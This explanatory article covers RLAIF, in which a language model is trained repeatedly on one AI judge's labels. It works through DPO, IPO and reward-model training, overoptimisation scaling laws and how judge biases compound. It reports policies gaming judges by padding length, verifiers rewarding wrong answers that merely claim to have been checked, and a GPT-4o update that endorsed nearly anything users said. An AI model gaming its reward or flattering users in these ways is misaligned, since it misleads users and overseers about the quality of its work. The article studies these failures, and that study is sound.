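# Training a language model repeatedly on one AI judge's labels: overfitting, judge exploitation and loss of variety

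## What does training on one AI judge's labels involve?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and then to imitate example answers that people wrote. Most developers add a further stage, in which the model writes its own answers and learns which are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators judge the answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the annotators with a language model, sometimes the one being trained. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF to make an assistant less harmful without human labels for harm.

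The judge is the model that labels the answers (some papers call it an "AI annotator"). The policy is the model being trained, named after the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A round is one cycle of sampling answers from the policy, having the judge label them, and training the policy on those labels. When the same judge supplies the labels over many rounds, the policy can fit them too closely, learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, or drift towards a few similar answers.

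Developers use AI judges partly because their labels cost less than human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that a label cost 6 cents from the language model GPT-4 and 67 cents from a human annotation service, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. The cheaper labels did no visible harm on their tasks. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from its starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, and had no preference between the two trained policies. AI labels also save time when the objective changes because, as Bai and colleagues note, the developer doesn't have to collect new human labels.

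Software can compare a maths answer with the known one or run a test suite, but it cannot tell whether code is maintainable or an essay is good. Human raters can judge these things, but slowly. A single attempt by an AI agent may now run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider far too long for people to judge quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of models to supply the reward for the next.

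### One round on one prompt

Lee and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. One prompt is a post whose author adopted two kittens from an agency, believes they caught a parasite in its foster home, and wants the adoption fee back. Suppose we sample two summaries from the policy. The more detailed one includes the agency's disclaimer of liability for vet bills, a diagnosis of the parasite Giardia two days later, and the owner's question about how to recover the fee. The shorter one includes only that the kittens have a parasite and that the owner wants to know about reimbursement.

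The judge's prompt contains instructions on what makes a good summary, followed by the post, both summaries, and a closing line that prompts it to write "1" or "2". In the version that worked best for summaries, the judge first writes out its reasoning about the two summaries. The researchers then record the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2", which carry more information than the choice alone.

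Those probabilities depend partly on which summary comes first. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and their smallest did so in 56%. They therefore asked the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities. If the judge gives the fuller summary 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the final label gives that summary 0.6 and the other 0.4.

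The two summaries and their label make up a preference pair. Training on the pair adjusts the policy's weights so that the fuller summary becomes a little more probable for this post and the terser one a little less. The adjustment also affects summaries of other posts, because the same weights produce every summary. Over many pairs, traits that distinguish preferred summaries from rejected ones, whether good coverage or mere length, become more common in the policy's summaries. In the next round, the updated policy writes new summaries and the same judge compares them.

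### How a verdict becomes an update

The standard methods rest on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build the rest of the machinery on it. The model supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

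$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. The label of 0.6 for the kitten summaries corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41, and a label of 0.9 would correspond to 2.2. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

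A reward model is a network that learns such scores from labels. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. For a graded label such as 0.6 to 0.4, they include a term for each possible outcome, multiplied by 0.6 or 0.4.

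Given a score, the obvious aim would be to push the policy's average score as high as it will go. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses in the scoring. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

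The policy is $\pi$, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the policy's starting point or its state after the previous round. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when they are the same, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this movement.

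This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either kitten summary, and the fuller one scores 0.41 higher. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the fuller summary three times for every two times it writes the terser one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so a small $\beta$ can turn a mild preference into near-certainty.

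Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs the same formula backwards. Solving it for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one takes the difference of their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss that involves only the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs:

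$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Training lowers the loss by raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with each measured against the reference model. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists other losses that can replace this one, including a squared version (IPO) and one built on a ReLU function (SLiC).

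Policy-gradient methods use an explicit score for each answer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers during training, and each answer becomes more or less probable depending on how far its score is above or below the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the expected score with an additional network and limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their relative scores instead of that estimate, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) explains. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, that group therefore provides no training signal.

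### Where the score comes from

A developer can put the judge in the training loop, with its weights frozen, and have it score each answer as the policy writes it. Lee and colleagues asked their judge for a score from 1 to 10, took the average weighted by the probability the judge gave each score, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had the judge decide whether a solution to a maths problem was correct and used that decision as the reward. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checks each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The developer can also have the frozen judge choose between two new answers and use its choice in a DPO-style loss, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues did in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024).

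In the older arrangement, the judge labels a fixed collection of pairs once, a reward model learns to reproduce the labels, and the reward model then scores the policy's outputs during training. Lee and colleagues did this in their main experiments, with the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and the extra-small version as the reward model. Because the judge doesn't run while the policy trains, a developer can use a bigger one.

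A policy can also judge itself. In a dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy and stayed frozen during training. Human raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. In a fully self-rewarding design, the same weights generate and judge the responses, so the judge changes with every update.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a policy that judges its own answers on tasks that rules and tests cannot verify. This policy replaces the separate reward model that gave each answer a single score. DeepSeek uses training data built around rubrics and only a small set of human annotations, and reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging together with its answering. DeepSeek trains a range of specialist models with GRPO and then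 distils them into the final one.

Other developers disclose less. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. The GLM-5 criteria cover instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only partly, so outsiders must guess how long a commercial model trains against the same judge.

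### Three gaps between the labels and what people want

All these methods push the policy towards answers that score well. Whether people would want those answers depends on how well the labels represent the judge, how well the reward model (if there is one) copies the judge, and how well the judge represents people.

The collected labels are only a sample of the judge's behaviour. The judge never saw most possible pairs, and it might label the same pair differently on another occasion, as it did with the kitten summaries. When Lee and colleagues had the judge reason without any randomness, it preferred the fuller summary. With the randomness turned up, it preferred the terser one because, it said, that summary mentioned Giardia, although only the fuller one does. A policy that closely fits such a label has learned a random error, which is the core of overfitting. More labels help because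 random errors average out. Their typical effect shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it.

A reward model adds its own errors. In Lee and colleagues' work on summaries, the judge agreed with human preferences in 78.0% of cases and the reward model trained on its labels agreed in 74.2%, though on different test sets. The reward model also goes out of date, because it learned from answers sampled before training changed the policy, and the new policy writes different answers. Liu and colleagues point out that accurate predictions on the original answers don't guarantee accurate predictions on the new ones. Accuracy on a fixed test set can also mislead. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from differently worded judge prompts. One matched human preferences 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, yet human raters preferred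 the policy trained with the less accurate model in 59% of comparisons.

A developer can update an outdated reward model by sampling answers from the current policy (on-policy data), having the judge label them, and retraining the reward model on those labels. DPO also needs fresh pairs, because a fixed set stops resembling what the policy writes as the policy changes. If the judge scores answers directly, no separate reward model is needed. Lee and colleagues compared direct scoring with a reward model trained on the judge's labels, using the same small judge for both. Raters preferred the summaries from the directly scored policy 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the reward model becoming outdated, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

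With unlimited, always fresh labels, the policy would learn exactly what the judge prefers. In statistical terms, Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that the judge does. Nothing in the training corrects the difference. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes this kind of systematic error as $\delta(x)$, a function of the input. The same input produces the same error each time, so collecting more labels does not cancel it. Another Reddit post in Lee and colleagues' data, unlike the kitten case, illustrates this kind of error. One summary mentioned a girlfriend's "lack of college graduation", and the judge marked it down for claiming that she had graduated. The judge's reasoning was generated without randomness, so asking again in the same way would produce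 the same misreading.

Average agreement can make this gap look small. The judge's 78% agreement with human preferences is slightly above the 73–77% at which human annotators agree with one another on the same kind of data, but Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human preference was confident, which raises its score. Training rewards whatever the judge overrates, so the judge's errors don't occur at their average rate during training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* warns that the training loop can amplify even small systematic biases.

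Measuring the gap requires a gold standard from outside the training loop. Brown-Cohen and Kenton used maths problems with known answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trained policies against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B and graded the results with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Known answers are safer, because a large judge may make the same mistakes as a small one from the same family.

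In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning from the judge for each pair and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% for a single verdict without randomness to 72.8% for sixteen verdicts at the most random setting. Using four samples instead of sixteen changed the results by no more than 0.4 points. Extra samples gave a more consistent estimate of the judge's own preference but did not bring it closer to human preferences.

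## Why does a rising judge score stop meaning better answers?

Training rewards high-scoring answers, whether they are good or the judge has overrated them. Early on, the score usually rises mostly because the answers improve. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but true quality levels off or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

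In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task, so a held-out test set exposes the problem. An overoptimised policy scores well on new prompts too, because the fault lies in the scoring. Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because it endorsed nearly anything users said. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in offline tests and trial users preferred it to the old version, although expert testers had said it felt off.

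### The score as quality plus error

Suppose an answer's score is $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the scoring error. Suppose also that $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If we sample many answers and pick one that scores 2, its expected quality and expected error are both 1, because $Q$ and $E$ have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score.

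Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version. With both means at zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\, s$$

If the error has variance 3 instead of 1, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 0.5. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so independent normal errors cannot make quality fall. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, so at least one of these assumptions must be false in practice.

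### Heavy tails, and errors that depend on quality

One possible explanation is the shape of the judge's error distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. A score of 10 could come from quality 5 plus error 5, or from quality 0 plus error 10. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. But if quality stays normal and the error has a heavy tail, so that doubling a large error makes it only 16 times rarer, the uneven split is about 17,000 times as likely as the even one. A very high score is then almost certainly due to a very large error, and is almost no evidence of quality.

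El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when quality is bounded and the score's error follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), stricter selection first raises the average quality of the selected answers, then sharply lowers it to the average without selection. In their illustration, this happens even though the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the quality's. By their rough rule, if score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, for example by keeping the best of eight answers, can already be harmful.

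*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty for drifting from the reference model does not reliably prevent this. If errors have the same heavy tail, and one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, a policy that writes such answers one time in a thousand gains at least one point of average score with no gain in quality. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for sampling two answers and keeping the better one. Errors further out in the tail give the same gain with even less divergence.

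Real scoring may not be this bad. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. A judge that marks answers from 1 to 10 cannot make an unbounded error. But their reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality, and they think this is the assumption that fails.

A version of their counterexample shows why independence matters. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. On middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, its errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet answers that score 2 have an average quality of 0.87, while those that score 4 average only 0.29. Among answers that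 score 4, overrated middling ones outnumber those that deserve the score by about 150 to 1, because answers that good are so rare.

Gao and colleagues suggest a more familiar cause of the same result. If longer answers are usually better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data. The extra length no longer improves the answers, but the reward model keeps raising their scores.

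### Why one judge's mistakes do not cancel

When a judge labels pairs of answers, some of its mistakes are random and others come from a consistent bias. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. An unbiased judge that has to choose would pick the longer one half the time, while a judge biased toward length would pick it, say, 60% of the time. The table shows how often a developer should expect the longer answer to win over many such pairs, plus or minus one standard error.

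| Labels collected | Unbiased judge | Judge with a taste for length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% ± 5 | 60% ± 5 |
| 10,000 | 50% ± 0.5 | 60% ± 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% ± 0.05 | 60% ± 0.05 |

With 100 labels, the bias is only twice the standard error, and a reward model might barely pick it up, but with a million labels it is 200 times the standard error. Adding labels averages out the random errors but not the bias, which is measured more precisely. The judge preferred the fuller kitten summary at the same 60% rate, so training with $\beta = 0.1$ could again produce odds of 58 to 1, this time in favour of the longer of two equally good answers.

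Random mistakes do far less damage. If chance reverses a quarter of the labels, an answer that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 70%, so it still comes out ahead. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured the effect on reward models trained with deliberately corrupted labels. Their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised and 75.7% with half randomised. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when every label was random.

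*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for human annotators. It presents a hypothesis about raters who work under stress and a plan for testing it. A group of people will share only some biases, but when one AI judge supplies every label, all its lasting biases are shared across the labels.

The biases the policy inherits depend on the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists preferences for the answer shown first and for long answers among the common biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the length bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned to one developer's models may not work on another's.

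A judge's preference for longer answers is an error only where it differs from people's own preferences. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), simulated annotators built from language models preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for human annotators. The simulated annotators favored lists less often than the humans did (63% against 69%).

The distinction also holds for verdicts of "right" or "wrong". Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers at random, a policy that is always wrong gets an average reward of 0.1 and can raise it by answering correctly. Now suppose the judge accepts exactly those wrong answers that end with a claim to have checked the result, and that these make up 10% of wrong answers when training starts. The initial false-positive rate is the same, but a policy that learns to add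 the claim gets full reward without solving anything. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from automated checks, describes this feedback loop, in which training reinforces the wrong answers that pass and makes them more common, so average reward can rise while performance falls.

A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much its errors will harm training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites an experiment that introduced systematic verification errors on arithmetic problems. The results ranged from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would occur. The paper also cites an experiment with random errors on school maths problems, in which rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones.

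### What a consistent judge hides

Dubois and colleagues ran an experiment that shows an advantage and a drawback of using one consistent judge. They started from a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and collected preference labels from three sources: crowdworkers; a pool of 13 simulated annotators based on three OpenAI models, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random; and GPT-4 with a single prompt and no randomness. They measured consistency by how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source, which was 35% for crowdworkers, 43% for the simulated pool and 10% for GPT-4.

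Researchers trained a reward model on labels from each of three sources: crowdworkers, a pool of judges with some labels deliberately flipped, and GPT-4. They optimised against each reward model, then had the source of its labels compare the resulting answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The pool made these comparisons without the added flips. As optimisation continued, the win rate rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the pool, but it did not fall with GPT-4.

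Dubois and colleagues think part of the difference arises because consistent labels are easier for a reward model to copy. But GPT-4 also graded the results, so answers that matched its preferences would have scored well whether or not they were better. Crowdworkers judged the results less favorably, preferring the policy trained on GPT-4's labels in 50% of comparisons, against 44% for the starting model and 55% for a policy trained on human labels. The policy trained on labels from the noisy pool of simulated judges won 43%, no better than the starting model. The single consistent judge was clearly more useful for training than the noisy pool, but its scores did not reveal the remaining gap. The experiment does not show how much of that gap came from GPT-4's biases.

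### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer it scored higher was always marked as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

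They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ selection samples $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, here PPO, changes the policy itself. They measured how far each had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ the divergence has an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score followed a simple curve in each case:

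$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method, the reward model and its data. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength in the training objective.

Each score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ and a peak score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ gives $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and a peak score of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

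With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. At $d = 4$, the gold score is back where it started.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and then fell more slowly. More distinct labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct labels brought a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same labels changed nothing.

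One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado. It scored this answer almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold model scored it below zero. Results on single prompts are erratic. With 30,000 candidates, the small model picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge.

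The pothole example shows the main limit of these curves for anyone who trains on one judge. The gold model supplied the labels and also set the standard for a good answer, so its own mistakes counted as quality. The experiment therefore measured only how badly the small reward models copied it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want is a further source of overoptimisation, which their set-up leaves out.

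### How much extra labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now propose one. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain in quality cannot exceed

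$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. If $K$ is the smaller, quality can grow with $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the early part of the curves from 2022. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the number of labels, further optimisation has no more information to use and risks exploiting errors.

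The logarithm appears because learning from comparisons resembles picking the best of many random draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Squaring the number of draws therefore increases that distance by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, as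 they did, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse. This is good evidence that training can tolerate many random mistakes, but it doesn't show what happens with a biased judge, because the gold model again provided both the labels and the final grades.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

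DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell under all three methods.

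With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately. Models trained with IPO declined the least, and the largest of them showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

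Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that very different policies can minimize the DPO loss. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each pair have changed relative to each other, and a dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. A is preferred to B in one label and B to A in another, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability. The policy could write each of them half the time, or write each 1% of the time and C 98% of the time, even though C appears in no label.

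In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Labels on the policy's current outputs could correct this kind of error because they would cover C. They would not correct the judge's bias toward longer answers, because the judge would apply the same bias to C.

In the summarisation runs too, the policies exploited length, especially smaller models and those under tighter penalties. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop the overoptimisation, so the policies must have been exploiting other features as well.

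The usual training statistics did not reveal the problem. Among models of the same size, the win rate had no visible relation to the training loss or to how often the score implied by a DPO-trained policy ranked labelled pairs correctly.

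## How do near-certain labels cause overfitting?

When a judge picks one of two answers, the simplest label is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. This hard label doesn't record how close the comparison was. A judge that gives the winner a probability of 0.51 produces the same label as one that gives it 0.99, and if the judge runs without randomness, asking it again will produce the same choice. A soft label records the probability instead, but that probability is often close to 0 or 1. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), the large version of PaLM 2 labelled popular datasets of summaries and conversations, and its labels clustered between 0.95 and 1.

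Reasoning before the verdict moves the labels even closer to certainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers and measured the standard deviation of its verdicts, counting one answer as 0 and the other as 1. The average was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. A standard deviation of 0.065 corresponds to a probability of about 0.4% for the rejected answer, and 0.002 to about 0.0004%.

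Bai and colleagues saw the same effect and attribute it to the judge's written reasoning, which usually names the better answer and so nearly determines the final word. The remaining uncertainty is in which reasoning the judge happens to write. Lee and colleagues' judge reached opposite verdicts on the kitten summaries in different runs, and a near-certain label from either run would have hidden that.

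In Wang and colleagues' tests, small judges often needed reasoning to compare two answers accurately. Dropping it lowered the accuracy of Prometheus 2, a judge with 7 billion parameters, from 75% to 33%, measured against unanimous human verdicts.

### Why the penalty stops working

The Bradley–Terry model turns a score gap $\Delta$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. To find the gap that reproduces a given label, rearrange this to $1/p - 1 = e^{-\Delta}$ and take logarithms:

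$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is 0.41 at $p = 0.6$, 1.39 at 0.8 and 4.60 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Moving a label from 0.99 to 0.999 widens the gap more than moving it from 0.5 to 0.9, although the judge's confidence has barely changed.

DPO fits the same gap through the policy's own probabilities. Its loss on a pair is lowest when

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

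The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model because a larger $\beta$ shrinks any finite gap. Keeping the odds at 58 to 1 between two answers that started out equally likely requires a $\beta$ of 0.1 for a label of 0.6 and 1.13 for a label of 0.99. No value of $\beta$ is large enough for a label of 1, because an infinite gap divided by $\beta$ is still infinite.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) identified near-certain labels as a cause of overfitting in DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Such labels are common when samples are small. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. Five independent raters will all choose A about a third of the time. If each pair in a dataset has only one hard label, every preference looks certain.

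Adding more human raters would correct this error, because the share who choose A would settle near 80%. Asking a judge without randomness again would not correct it, because the verdict would be the same each time. The developer instead has to read the judge's probabilities or sample its reasoning several times.

Training stops long before the odds become infinite. With a hard label, the strength of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the policy's current implied probability that the labelled winner is the better response. This factor shrinks but never reaches zero, so how far the policy moves depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps. With a soft label $p$, the factor is $p-\rho$, which is zero when the policy matches the label and turns negative if the policy overshoots, pulling it back.

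Training a separate reward model gives some protection against this overfitting, which DPO lacks because it doesn't train one. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model underfits labels of 0 and 1, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still counter them.

### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues propose a loss called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its underlying objective rewards the policy for an answer's probability of winning, where DPO's rewards it for the log-odds. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some force. For labelled pairs, the loss becomes

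$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty strength. Training raises the winner's relative log-probability to $1/(2\tau)$ and lowers it again if it goes further.

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and the judge always prefers the first. The first answer wins three quarters of the time against a random draw from the two (counting a match against itself as half a win), and the second wins one quarter. The target is the difference between these win rates, 0.5, divided by $\tau$. The best policy writes the preferred answer 62% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. DPO's best policy writes it every time at any penalty strength.

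IPO can also use soft labels, which change its target to $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. The table shows the resulting odds of writing the preferred answer when the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1. The two penalties work on different scales, so the growth down each column is more informative than the difference between columns.

| Label $p$ | Bradley–Terry gap | Odds under DPO | Odds under IPO |
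|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | about a million to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | about $10^{20}$ to 1 | 134 to 1 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 148 to 1 |

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. One had three possible answers and three labels, which ranked A above B, B above C, and A above C. The model trained with DPO ended up giving only A at every penalty strength they tried, while the model trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model as the penalty grew.

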